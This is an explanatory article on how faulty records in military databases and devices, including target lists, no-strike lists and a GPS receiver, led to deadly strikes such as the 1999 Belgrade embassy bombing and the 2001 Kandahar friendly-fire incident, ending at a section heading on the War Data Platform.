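# How errors in non-combat military data systems lead to lethal decisions

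## From database record to strike

Armed forces rely on many non-combat data systems when they decide what to attack. Intelligence agencies keep databases of foreign military sites, and planners keep lists of hospitals, schools and embassies that their own forces must not hit. Supply officers track equipment, and personnel offices hold files on people. Since the late 2010s, analysts have also used artificial intelligence (AI) trained on labelled images and records. A mistake in any of these systems can lead to deaths, because the people who later choose, approve and attack a target rely on this data and seldom see the place themselves. Known cases range from the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 to the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

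### Systems upstream of the attack

International debate about military AI has dealt mostly with weapons that pick and attack targets on their own. In *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Grand-Clément (2023) examined the tasks that come before the narrow "downstream" ones of selecting and engaging a target. She counted 18 of these "upstream" tasks in four areas.

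| Area | Upstream tasks |
|---|---|
| Command and control | Analyse targets; choose weapons and quantities; assess weapon effects; estimate collateral damage and identify protected sites; plan the mission; plan for contingencies; plan and adapt manoeuvres; assess the campaign's impact |
| Information management | Clean and combine surveillance data; analyse those data; analyse own, friendly and enemy capabilities; analyse terrain, infrastructure and effects on civilians; summarise the findings; pass them along the chain of command; keep information and communications secure |
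| Logistics | Supply, transport and protect a deployment; monitor the condition of people and equipment |
| Training | Train personnel and run simulations |

Grand-Clément meant the list as a frame for discussion, and she left out daily administration such as human resources and payroll. That exclusion is hard to defend, since an enemy can use a leaked personnel file to find where someone lives. An upstream system is better understood as any system that people use before they select or attack a target, including personnel records. The boundary between upstream tasks and target selection is also unclear, because her first upstream task, identifying the most relevant targets, is close to selecting them.

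Some upstream systems only store data, while a decision-support system also sorts it or recommends actions to the people who decide. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) note in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that armies have used such software for decades. Older systems, such as a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, follow fixed rules and give the same output for the same input. AI systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and their users often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze et al. also question the word "support", because in many cases these systems seem to weaken the human role they are supposed to help.

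Many AI systems learn from examples that people have assigned to categories, called training labels, such as "tank" for a photograph or "fighter" for a phone user's file. The software learns whatever the examples under one label have in common, so a label that people applied too loosely will distort the results. A false positive is a case that the system puts in a category where it does not belong, such as a tractor flagged as a tank or a shopkeeper flagged as a fighter.

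### One building's way through the process

The American procedure is public in some detail. *Target Development Standards* (2016), a 230-page manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sets out how analysts prepare a target. Aftergood (2016) reported its disclosure that November in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*. The wider doctrine is in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Commanders may tailor parts of the process, and the rules may have changed since, but it is clear enough who does what to follow a single building through the process.

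Suppose a foreign army keeps spare parts in a storehouse on the edge of a depot. An American analyst finds it in satellite images and opens a record in the target database, the official list of facilities that US forces may attack. In both documents, this database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), kept by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Its successor, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is delayed. The storehouse receives a permanent identifier, called a "basic encyclopedia" (BE) number, and a function code for its main purpose, here military storage. If one site serves several purposes, analysts can open separate records, distinguished by a suffix to the BE number.

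The DIA runs the database, but various military agencies and commands maintain the intelligence behind each BE number, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). In the controlled part of MIDB, only the "responsible producer", the organisation in charge of that subject, can create, update or delete an entry, and everyone else must send a change request. This prevents careless edits, but an analyst elsewhere who spots a mistake has to wait for the responsible producer to fix it. Analysts date their remarks and attach a confidence level, which the software sets to "Truth Cannot Be Judged" if they leave it blank.

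Target development begins once a commander's plan gives a reason to attack the depot's supplies. Targeteers, the specialists who prepare targets for the command that would fight there, open an electronic folder on the storehouse. They describe the building well enough to distinguish it from nearby buildings, explain what it does for the enemy, predict what its loss would change and list their sources. They add imagery and reports, but much of the folder's data comes directly from MIDB. A separate reviewer then checks that the folder meets the standard, and the storehouse becomes a candidate target.

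#### Vetting and validation

In vetting, intelligence agencies judge whether the folder describes the building correctly. The standard participants are the Central Intelligence Agency, the DIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. They normally have ten working days for a batch of about twenty targets, or 48 hours if the command can justify the rush. Each agency compares the folder with its own intelligence and votes to concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain. An agency with no expertise or intelligence on the target must abstain. If an agency does not answer, the staff may not record that as an abstention and must tell the officer who validates the target.

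These rules are sensible. The abstention rule should stop four agencies from all endorsing the same old report, but it cannot help when an agency's own reporting is out of date. The commander may also attack even if an agency disagrees.

Commanders can also skip vetting. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against this, warning that it could significantly raise the operational risk. In 2018 they called vetting "optional" and reserved it for targets that the commander considers dual-use or at high risk of mischaracterisation, because vetting everything would strain the agencies. The workload is a real problem, but the commander has to guess which records are doubtful and may not suspect a wrong record that looks correct.

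Operations staff and lawyers validate the target. A general or admiral appointed by the commander decides, on a legal adviser's recommendation, whether attacking the storehouse would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The officer uses the folder, the plan and those rules to decide twice, first whether to approve the target for planning and later whether to approve it for attack.

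Vetting checks whether the facts about a target are accurate, and validation checks whether attacking it serves the plan and is permitted. An accurate folder on a building of no use to the plan will pass vetting and fail validation. People are killed when the folder is wrong and the target still passes validation. If the folder describes a clinic as a parts store, a careful lawyer will advise, correctly on that evidence, that the force may attack it. A shared-source error occurs when several checks miss a mistake because they all rely on the same faulty record.

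#### From the no-strike list to the damage assessment

Targeteers check a target and its surroundings against the no-strike list, which records protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. The list is a less independent safeguard than it looks, because it is stored in MIDB beside the target lists and depends on analysts having recorded a place's protected function. Targeteers who find an unlisted hospital while preparing a target have until 30 days after vetting to propose a record for it. Some protected places, such as residential areas, may never get a record, so a building's absence from the list is weak evidence that it is a legitimate target.

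Next, targeteers match a weapon to the building and choose an aimpoint. Only analysts with a special certificate may enter the aimpoint's latitude, longitude and elevation. This work demands precision, but it doesn't include checking who is inside the building. The Joint Chiefs do recommend checking the building's function against current imagery every five years.

Trained specialists then estimate the collateral damage, meaning the expected harm to civilians and civilian property, from the aimpoint, the weapon, the surroundings and any concerns the agencies raised during vetting. If no agency raised any, the record carries the remark "No Collateral Damage Considerations Submitted During IC Vetting" ("IC" is the intelligence community). The remark is the same whether the agencies looked and found nothing or never looked. The estimate covers harm beyond the intended target, so a clinic recorded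 as a storehouse may be treated as the target itself and left out of the expected civilian harm. Commanders refer a strike to the Secretary of Defense or the President when the expected harm exceeds a set level, so a record that omits civilians can also keep the decision at a lower level of command.

The air, land and sea components nominate targets, and the joint force commander approves a single list, ranked by priority. Targeteers condense each target's folder into a brief, so planners read a summary of a folder that itself drew on a database. The planners then assign aircraft and munitions and issue the orders.

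The attacking unit plans its mission from the order, the coordinates and the target material. Under doctrine, commanders should watch for changes up to the last moment, and observing the target can still expose a mistake. For planned targets, though, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe these last steps as mainly confirming earlier decisions. A crew that releases a guided weapon from far away may have little information about the target besides its coordinates.

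After the strike, the component's staff use mission reports and new intelligence to assess whether the weapon hit, what it destroyed, whether the enemy has lost the function they meant to remove, and what collateral damage the strike caused. But they measure success against the same target folder, so a precise hit on the wrong building can at first look like a success.

#### Keeping the record current

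Years can pass between the first entry and the attack. In that time, an army may leave a storehouse and a clinic may move in. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want analysts to monitor listed targets continually, and each command sets its own limit on how old the intelligence may be. Once the intelligence on a target passes that limit, the validating officer must be told. The target is then removed from the list and should be vetted and validated again before it returns. Commands should also review the target lists in their standing plans at least every three years.

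Within the age limit, however, a building is vetted again only if someone has observed a significant change in its use. That works for sites that analysts are watching, but a minor storehouse among thousands of records may get no attention until a war starts and planners turn to the list.

### Planned strikes and strikes decided in minutes

The steps so far describe deliberate targeting, in which staff know of the target beforehand and have time for each step. Dynamic targeting covers targets that are found, or become worth attacking, during operations already under way, usually within the current 24-hour period. For example, a hidden launcher may move into the open, or troops on the ground may call for help, and the decision may have to be made within minutes.

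The sequence is then find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Sensors detect something, and operators identify it, locate it and keep it in view. The staff validate it, check the restrictions and the no-strike list, estimate collateral damage and pick a weapon. After the attack, they take a first look at the result. One aircraft with both sensors and weapons can do nearly all of this. The same general standards apply, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that targeting staff may know such a target in less detail. In the 2016 manual, the Joint Chiefs also acknowledged that forces in a crisis may attack targets that were never vetted, and asked commands to keep a standing list of sensitive sites for that situation.

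Planned and rapid strikes tend to fail differently. A planned strike relies on old records, and the typical danger is that they are out of date. In a rapid strike, someone is usually watching the target but has little time to find out what other offices know about it. The two kinds overlap, because staff can prepare a target months ahead without setting the time of attack.

### Five ways a record can be wrong

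"Bad data" is too loose a term because it covers different faults that need different checks. The storehouse can illustrate most of these faults.

- The record was false when somebody entered it. The building never held military parts, and the analyst misread an image or trusted a bad source. Vetting exists for this fault, and it works if at least one agency has independent knowledge of the place.
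- The record was true once but is out of date. The army has left and the clinic has moved in. An agency that consults its own old files will confirm the entry in good faith, so only a fresh look at the building helps.
- The record is correct, but it sits where the decision-maker does not look. The clinic's staff have sent their coordinates to a headquarters, and an officer there has filed them properly, yet the crew overhead is working from another list. More accurate data would change nothing here. Somebody has to connect the two systems or pick up a telephone.
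- The record is correct but attached to the wrong person or place. There really is a parts store, two streets away, and someone has tied its description to the clinic's coordinates. With people, the same thing happens when analysts assign one man's phone or history to another who shares his name. Each half of such a record can survive checking, and the fault lies in the link between them.
- The record is exposed to an enemy. It may be accurate in every detail, such as a list of local people who worked for a foreign army, with their addresses. The danger then comes from the other side, which can use the list to find them. Vetting, validation and the no-strike list offer no protection, because the attacker is not the force that kept the record.

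## The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

Shortly before midnight on 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. NATO was in the seventh week of an air campaign meant to stop Yugoslavia's repression in Kosovo. The crew hit the coordinates they had received. By the US government's account, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement (FDSP), a Yugoslav arms-buying office some 300 metres away. The mistake arose because an officer had worked out the wrong position for the FDSP headquarters, and the embassy's address in American databases had been out of date since 1996.

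Most of the public information comes from two officials. Thomas Pickering, an under secretary of state, presented the findings in Beijing in June, and the State Department released his text, *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999). George Tenet, the director of central intelligence (DCI), gave the House intelligence committee much the same account in July, in his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The two accounts agree on almost every point, but they may not be independent. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, testified beside Tenet and said he was working from the same evidence as Pickering.

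### How the CIA located the wrong building

In March 1999 the military command was looking for more targets because the campaign was lasting longer than its planners had hoped. CIA officers suggested the FDSP. The agency normally advised on which kinds of target mattered and left the coordinates to others. This time it assembled the whole nomination itself, which Tenet called "precedent-setting". It had no procedural guidelines for its officers to follow.

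They had the FDSP's correct street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but needed coordinates for a guided bomb. In mid-April they consulted two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None marked the FDSP. The 1989 map was made before the embassy moved, and the 1996 map omitted the embassy. The 1997 map showed the embassy at its former site in Old Belgrade and an unidentified building at the embassy's actual location.

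An intelligence officer in Washington then estimated the position from house numbers on other streets. Pickering described the procedure to the Chinese government in some detail:

1. The officer took the street grid of New Belgrade from the 1997 map.
2. On it he marked three buildings with known addresses, the Hyatt Hotel, the Intercontinental Hotel and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party. All three were about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti.
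3. He drew parallel lines from these addresses across to Bulevar Umetnosti.
4. He assumed that house numbers on Bulevar Umetnosti matched those at the other end of each line, and so worked out where number 2 should be.

Soldiers use the techniques Tenet called "intersection" and "resection" to fix a position in the field. Someone who can see two landmarks takes a compass bearing on each, draws the bearings as lines on a map and finds where they cross. The officer in Washington had no compass bearings for the FDSP and used house numbers instead.

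That works only if parallel streets share one numbering system, with odd and even numbers on the same sides and matching numbers at the same point along each street. Pickering admitted that several of these assumptions were wrong, without saying which, and one wrong assumption can be enough to spoil the result. If one street begins further along than its neighbour, or has wider plots, number 2 on the first can stand opposite number 20 on the second. One confirmed address on Bulevar Umetnosti would have been more useful than the three reference buildings, which were all on other streets. Adding more buildings from other streets would not have helped.

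The size of the miss also suggests that the numbering caused it. A line drawn one degree off is only about 28 metres out after a mile, so a 300-metre error would require a line more than ten degrees off.

### Why the later checks found nothing

The nomination was reviewed at three CIA meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had located the building. The package was sent without a warning that its coordinates were an estimate. Tenet told the committee that he would have approved it too, because he would have assumed his staff had already asked such questions.

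The CIA sent the package to the Pentagon and to its own representative at the US European Command at the same time. Hamre (1999) explained in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* that several intelligence agencies were supposed to evaluate any target developed in Washington before it went for approval, but that did not happen here. The European Command sent forward what looked like a finished package, and the Joint Staff accepted it as one. Senior officers asked whether the FDSP was a lawful target, how its loss would affect Yugoslavia's war effort and how to limit the damage around it. They did not ask whether the building was the FDSP, because officials at the approval stage normally assumed that a target's location was correct.

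The European Command's staff checked the coordinates by comparing the figures on the target's data sheet with those that an analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), now the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, had entered in the database. Tenet and Pickering called this check circular, because it could catch a typing error but not reveal that the coordinates belonged to another building.

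The search for protected sites should have been a second chance to catch the error. Staff searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and similar sites near the aimpoint. They found none because every database that listed the Chinese embassy placed it at its old site, about four miles away. In a message to CIA staff of 14 May 1999, Tenet said the databases of the DIA, NIMA and the European Command lacked the correct location. According to Pickering, the agencies had not built the target database and the no-strike list independently, so the old address went uncorrected in both.

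Satellite images showed an office building without visible flags or seals. Staff noticed an athletic facility nearby and set the attack for midnight partly so that the facility would be empty.

The embassy's correct address was in the Belgrade phone book and on the diplomatic list, and American diplomats had visited the building. A 1997 intelligence report also gave the address, but the report was about something else and nobody copied the address into a database. Some CIA and Pentagon employees knew where the embassy was, but nobody consulted them because nobody was trying to locate it.

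In the CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999), the agency's Balkan task force says its analysts followed the internal online discussion about the FDSP but did not take part because they had no special knowledge that would have exposed the mistake. Each analyst probably did lack such knowledge, but as a result, regional specialists saw the nomination proceed without anyone asking them to find a person who knew the city.

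Tenet told the committee that no agency can keep its data current for every city in the world, and that its databases were built to catalogue targets, not places to avoid. That is fair in general, but it is a weak excuse when NATO had been bombing Belgrade for weeks. Nancy Pelosi, then a member of the committee, said that one agency had blamed the poor database on Yugoslavia's place at the bottom of its intelligence priorities. Tenet "vehemently" disagreed about the country's priority, but later conceded that database work might not have had the same priority. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reports that a secret paper Tenet issued in March 1999, two months before the strike, listed the state of the intelligence databases among his main concerns.

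### The officer who raised doubts

One CIA officer suspected that the target was the wrong building. Targeting was not his job, but he heard of the nomination by chance and remembered information from a few years earlier that put the FDSP a block away.

On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned an officer at the task force headquarters in Naples to report the discrepancy and say he was trying to resolve it. He did not know that the building was on a target list. That evening he found information that tended to confirm his suspicion, but did not manage to pass it on before leaving for a training course on 6 and 7 May. When he returned to his office on Friday afternoon, he learned that the strike was planned for that night. He could not reach his first contact in Naples. A second officer there told him the aircraft was already on its way.

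Accounts conflict on what the officer said next. According to Tenet, he tried to explain that the building might not be the headquarters. The officers in Europe recalled him saying that it might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate FDSP target. Committee staff interviewed the people on both ends of the calls and provisionally attributed the discrepancy to miscommunication. The two official accounts also differ slightly on the timing. Tenet placed the officer's questions "very late in the process", while Pickering said that the officer had doubts early on and had been trying to check them with working-level contacts.

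Hamre told the committee that the headquarters had the authority to stop a strike and had used it several times during the campaign. The bomber's long flight from Missouri left some time to stop this one. But the officer had no formal way to raise his doubt. He was outside the targeting process, he did not suspect that the target was an embassy, and neither he nor the people he called took the matter to a senior officer. Julian Dixon, the committee's ranking Democrat, argued that even if the officer had stopped the bombing, this would not have shown that the system worked. Dixon was right, because the last chance to save the embassy depended on one man's memory and on who answered his calls.

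### Casualties, punishments and promised repairs

Pickering put the number of injured at 20. *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000), a report for the US Congress, gives 27 in its description of the compensation. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and agreed to seek a further $28 million for the embassy.

In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one employee. Six others, including a senior official and four managers, received punishments ranging from oral warnings to letters of reprimand, according to The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing*. Swan (2000) reported for Voice of America that the punishments also barred them from raises and promotions for a year. Sources differ on the total. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000), the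 American side reported eight sanctioned officers, including the one it fired. Tenet commended the officer who had made the calls.

These penalties fell on CIA staff, although the faulty databases belonged to the DIA, NIMA and the European Command. One CIA operative later sued. His lawyers said the agency had falsely blamed him and other mid- and lower-ranking employees, according to the Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable* (2001). He claimed his boss could have prevented the strike by checking with sources who knew Belgrade firsthand. His account of who was at fault is untested, but Tenet had already conceded that such people should have been consulted.

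The officials promised a good deal:

- The DIA and NIMA set up rapid procedures for critical database updates.
- Government agencies would report every foreign embassy that moved or opened, so that analysts could enter it in the databases.
- In future conflicts, the United States would ask other governments to help locate their facilities.
- The Joint Staff would carefully review every target folder nominated in Washington.
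- Hamre expected to recommend that folders for uncertain targets, such as city offices, state how analysts had located the building and how confident they were.

The last of these would have been the most useful in April 1999. Hamre said that senior officers would have questioned the location if the folder had shown how the analyst found it. Tenet also wanted people who knew a city, such as the CIA's station chief and the defence attaché, to sign off on targets there. Hamre cautioned that nobody could review every target that way in a big war, since American forces had processed 2,000 strikes a night in the 1991 Gulf War, but he agreed that such people should help compile the no-strike list. The reporting duty covered embassies, but the officials announced no equivalent for schools or clinics.

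Hamre also said that the targeting system had worked for 99.9 percent of more than 900 targets, and that he knew of no other case in which staff had located a target in the wrong building. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. He counted 30 incidents of unintended damage in the campaign, and investigators had not yet established the cause of 14 of them. Locating an office block wrongly might also attract little notice if no foreign government complained. Tenet said that the FDSP was the only target the CIA had nominated, which means the agency made an error in its only attempt.

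### The dispute over intent

China never accepted that the bombing was an accident. Its foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, told Pickering so in June, and CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing* reported China's position that the United States must have known where the embassy was. The ministry later added that the building had unmistakable symbols on it. Early American statements, which blamed the bombing largely on an outdated map, had not helped convince China, and Pickering himself called some of them "confused and contradictory".

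In October 1999 the London *Observer* and the Danish newspaper *Politiken* reported that NATO had bombed the embassy on purpose because it was relaying Yugoslav military communications. The *Irish Times* article "Britain denies Chinese embassy bombed deliberately by NATO" quotes one of the *Observer*'s unnamed sources, a NATO officer who had monitored Yugoslav broadcasts from Macedonia. He said the signals stopped for 24 hours after NATO bombed President Milosevic's residence on 23 April. According to the version retold in *In These Times*, NATO had taken the embassy off a list of prohibited targets.

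The British government denied the story and told Parliament in December that it still considered the bombing a tragic accident (Hansard, 1999). The defence analyst William Arkin also concluded that the CIA had simply picked the wrong building, in Salon's *A "boneheaded" bombing* (2000). The media watch group Fairness and Accuracy in Reporting (FAIR) objected in *New York Times on Chinese Embassy Bombing* that Arkin had interviewed only American officers about a story based on accounts from European officers. The Diplomat's *25 Years Later* (2024) reports a different motive for the bombing, citing unnamed Western security experts who said the embassy held parts of an American F-117 stealth aircraft, shot down 41 days before the strike, which China wanted to study.

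Pickering had responded to the suspicion of intent before the newspapers published. He said a deliberate attack would have wrecked President Clinton's China policy, and that the United States needed China's support at the UN Security Council to end the Kosovo war. This is a good argument that the president didn't order the strike, but it is weaker against the possibility that a small group acted alone. To rule out such a group, Pickering pointed out that the errors arose in separate places and that some dated back to 1997, when nobody could have foreseen the strike. It follows that nobody planted the old address for this purpose, though somebody who knew about the error could still have exploited it.

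Hamre said he had read thousands of pages and interviewed dozens of people without finding any sign that anyone knew the target was the embassy, though he was investigating his own government. The error account still explains more of the known detail, including the odd method, the embassy's absence from the databases and the confused calls to Naples. The deliberate-attack account relies on sources whom readers cannot identify, but a document could prove one of its claims, that NATO removed the embassy at its new address from a list of prohibited targets. Somebody would have had to enter that address first, and the American account depends on nobody having done so.

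## Supply and equipment data: Kandahar, 2001, and the War Data Platform

On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on American soldiers and their Afghan allies north of Kandahar. As in the 1999 Belgrade bombing, the bomb hit the coordinates that the crew had received. The coordinates came from a handheld navigation receiver that had restarted after a battery change. Military receivers are not weapons, and drivers and medics use them too. The US military now collects stock and readiness records, which seem even further from combat, in the War Data Platform, a system meant for fighting as well as accounting.

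### The battery change

A team of Green Berets, the US Army's special forces, was escorting Hamid Karzai towards Kandahar, the Taliban's last stronghold. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, the team and Karzai's fighters had captured the village of Showali Kowt and made its clinic their headquarters. By the morning of 5 December the fighting had mostly stopped. Some Taliban remained on ridges across the river, and a commander in a second team, which had arrived the night before, asked for air strikes on them.

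Much of what is public about the next few minutes comes from a senior defence official whom the *Washington Post* did not name. Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, gives the official's account of what an Air Force controller on the ground did:

1. He used a Precision Lightweight GPS Receiver, known to soldiers as a "plugger", to calculate the Taliban position for a Navy F/A-18, in minutes and seconds.
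2. A B-52 then approached. Its crew needed the position in decimal degrees, so he did a second calculation and recorded the result.
3. The battery died, and he replaced it.
4. The receiver came back on showing its own position. He did not realise this, and he gave those figures to the B-52.

The two formats made the mistake harder to notice. Converting a position to decimal degrees means dividing the minutes by 60 and the seconds by 3,600, then adding both to the degrees, so an invented latitude of 31° 45′ 36″ becomes 31.76°. Nobody could see at a glance that the B-52's coordinates were for a different place from the F/A-18's. The controller's own position would also have looked plausible, because a target two kilometres due north has a latitude only about 0.018 degrees higher.

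Loeb does not say where the controller had recorded the second result. The Los Angeles Times reports that he failed to re-enter the target's coordinates after the battery change, which suggests that he had kept them in the receiver. If he had written them on paper, he could have compared them with the new display.

The bomb killed three Green Berets. Karzai, who was in a schoolhouse next to the clinic, escaped with cuts from flying glass. Later that day he was announced as the leader of Afghanistan's interim government, which was due to take power on 22 December.

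Counts of the Afghan dead range from five to about 25. Pentagon officials told reporters that day that five Afghans had died and 19 Americans were wounded, according to *Defense Department Report, December 5*. They also said the bomb had exploded about 100 metres from the troops, which made it sound like a near miss. Loeb later reported five Afghans killed, and 18 Afghans and 20 Americans injured. The Los Angeles Times gives the Pentagon's count as six Afghan dead, but one of Karzai's bodyguards put the number close to 25, and Karzai's brother Ahmed said he had lost 25 men. A Central Command spokesman saw no reason to challenge the local figures and said, "We do not have good numbers." The local count deserves more weight because there was no official Afghan death toll, although both men may have been repeating the same count.

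### Training or design

Central Command, which ran the war, had not released its investigation when Loeb wrote. The often-repeated claim that poor training caused the accident therefore comes from the unnamed official. He called the error "an understandable mistake under the stress of operations" and said it broke no procedure, but he also thought the Air Force and Army had a serious training problem. Later accounts add little confirmation. *Air Power Against Terror*, a history of the Afghan air campaign, treats the battery explanation as settled but cites only the two newspaper articles for it. The explanation is still probably right, because it accounts for a guided bomb landing so precisely on the position of the man who had requested it.

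The official's remedy was to make sure that people understood what the receiver did after a battery change. In *Combat fire support*, Harel treats the accident as a mode error, in which a device is in one state while its user believes it is in another. The battery change switched the receiver from its targeting mode to its navigation mode without any alert that the controller noticed. Harel argues that the design should have prevented the switch.

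The receiver's original default of showing its own position after a battery change suits a driver who wants to know where he is, but it is dangerous for a controller calling in a bomb. A designer could serve both by clearly labelling the coordinates as the user's own position, or by making the controller confirm the target again before reading it out.

Training alone often fails to prevent harm from this kind of fault. In *The Role of Trust and Interaction in Global Positioning System Related Accidents*, Johnson, Shea and Holloway describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket in 1995. The ship lost its satellite signal about half an hour after leaving port, and its navigation unit switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading. The unit was designed to sound a warning for about a second and display the letters "DR". The officers knew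 what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. Wind and sea then pushed the ship 17 miles from the position the unit showed.

The master had also told his officers to plot the ship's position by hand, but they took the positions from the GPS unit. The plots therefore repeated the error they were supposed to catch, as the European Command's check had done before the Belgrade strike. In another accident, a seaplane pilot landed on water with his wheels down while correcting GPS coordinates. Johnson and colleagues, discussing that case, cite the argument that retraining treats the symptoms but not the cause.

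The American military's next handheld receiver was not much easier to use. For *The Application of Human-Systems Integration*, Hebeler, McKneely and Rigsbee (2012) interviewed 99 service members, the largest group being 24 vehicle drivers. Many complained that the device was bulky and difficult to use, and most did not know everything it could do. The study concluded that the receiver's designers had not adequately considered its users. Because it covers a later model, the study cannot establish what was wrong with the receiver used at Kandahar, but it suggests that relying on every user to know every default is optimistic.

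Ding (2024) looks for the cause earlier still, in the choices that procurement officials and contractors make when they develop military software. Ding studies four cases: the *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Patriot missile batteries that hit friendly forces in 2003, the USS *McCain* collision of 2017 and the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Ding accepts that human error played a part in all four. The argument also fits Kandahar well, though it is not one of the cases, because somebody chose the receiver's default long before the controller had to rely on it.

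#### Would reading the coordinates back have helped?

Harel also proposes that the aircrew tell the ground unit where they intend to shoot and wait for it to confirm the point. He says safety guidelines included this step from 1993, after an accident at Tze'elim, an Israeli training base. The step is easy, but whether it catches an error depends on what the controller compares the coordinates with. If the controller had checked them against his receiver, they would have matched, and he would have confirmed a strike on his own position. To catch the error, he needed to plot the point on a map, or convert the position he had given the F/A-18 minutes earlier and compare the two.

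A check by someone else against the known positions of friendly troops would have been better, because it would not have depended on the controller's display. The Army later had a system for this, the Blue Force Tracker, which shows commanders where their own forces are. In many vehicles, the tracker got its position from the handheld receiver. Drivers told Hebeler and colleagues that they often left the receiver in the vehicle because it was hard to reconnect and the cables tended to break. The tracker would then show the vehicle but might not show soldiers who had walked away from it.

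### From Advana to the War Data Platform

The wrong figures at Kandahar existed for a few minutes and reached one aircraft, but an error in a supply database can go uncorrected for years, and every program that uses the database will reproduce it. The Pentagon is now connecting many more programs to such data.

Its finance office originally built a system called Advana, short for "advancing analytics", to pull data from business systems that mostly could not exchange it. On 9 January 2026 the deputy secretary of war ordered an overhaul. His memo, the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. It divides the work among three teams:

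- The War Data Platform team expands the shared layer of data and standardises access to it, so that the whole department can quickly build applications, including AI agents that carry out tasks with little supervision.
- The Advana for Financial Management team helps the department pass its financial audits.
- The WDP Application Services team moves the remaining applications to the new platform and helps other offices connect their own.

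In the same memo, the deputy secretary told officials to expand the platform "for warfighting and intelligence missions" and, citing the audit, to prioritize collecting and checking financial, acquisition, logistics and readiness data. Accountants and planners both want to know how many bombs the military owns. But planners also need to know which base holds them, whether they work and whether aircraft there can carry them, details that accountants can often do without.

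DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026) reports that the platform uses more than 700 data sources. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in June 2026 that his staff had added dozens of live feeds during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, as the command there asked for them. He wanted the platform to become a "single repository of truth" for data the department had kept in separate places. His quoted remarks deal with the speed, format and structure of the feeds but do not explain how anyone checked the contents, which is harder when a command needs a feed at once.

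Some of the criticism in DefenseScoop concerns the five-year contract, worth up to $821 million, that Accenture Federal Services won to integrate the platform. A former senior defence official, who is unnamed and may have an interest in the matter, objected that the department had hired the same kind of consultancy, and many of the same people, behind what the official called Advana's "prior failure". More usefully, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, asked on the record why earlier contracts worth billions had not already produced an integrated set of data for military planning. He said that without tagged and evaluated data, the Pentagon falls back on poorly structured local datasets.

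### What the audits show about the data

The best public evidence on the underlying records comes from the department's financial audits. Vincent (2026) reports in *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* that the department had failed eight times to obtain a clean opinion on its accounts as a whole. A clean opinion means that the auditor found the financial statements fair in all important respects. The department now aims to obtain one for fiscal year 2027 on its working capital fund, which covers the Defense Logistics Agency and much of military transport, and one for 2028 on the whole department.

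The audits have also identified "material weaknesses", which are gaps in an organisation's controls serious enough that a large error could go unnoticed. In November 2026, senior officials said they would no longer treat these weaknesses as a main measure of progress while they worked towards the 2028 deadline. The comptroller, Jules Hurst, still wanted to fix them in the long term. He also said that clean audit opinions now covered about 56 percent of the department's assets, the first time the share had exceeded half.

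Hurst told Vincent that the department could not repair and modernise all its old systems in two years. Instead, staff are copying their data into the War Data Platform to create what he called "an authoritative data environment for conducting the audit". They have connected 70 systems that hold most of the financial data. Commercial software then compares transactions across systems and helps staff find sources with errors, partly with AI.

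This is a reasonable way to meet a deadline, and it could improve the data. If one system lists 60 missiles at a base and another lists 40, people may not notice the discrepancy until both figures are in the same place. But if both systems took their figure from the same mistaken entry, the software will find no discrepancy. The only sure way to catch such a shared-source error is to count the missiles.

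The word "authoritative" is a bigger concern. Hurst used it about an audit, but the platform also supplies data to other applications, and a planner who sees one of its figures may reasonably assume that someone has fixed the system it came from. If staff correct an error in the platform but not in the original database, anyone still using that database will see a different number from the planner.

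Still, the result of an audit is weak evidence of whether the record for a particular bomb is right. Auditors can withhold a clean opinion because they cannot verify the records, even if many of them are right. They can also give a clean opinion when the books place 40 bombs at the wrong base, since the total value is the same. The eight failures are therefore good evidence that the department's controls were weak, but poor evidence of how often its stock figures are wrong. For targeting, it would help more to publish, at least in general terms, the share of entries that physical counts of munitions showed to have the wrong quantity, place or condition.

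### How a wrong stock record could change a strike

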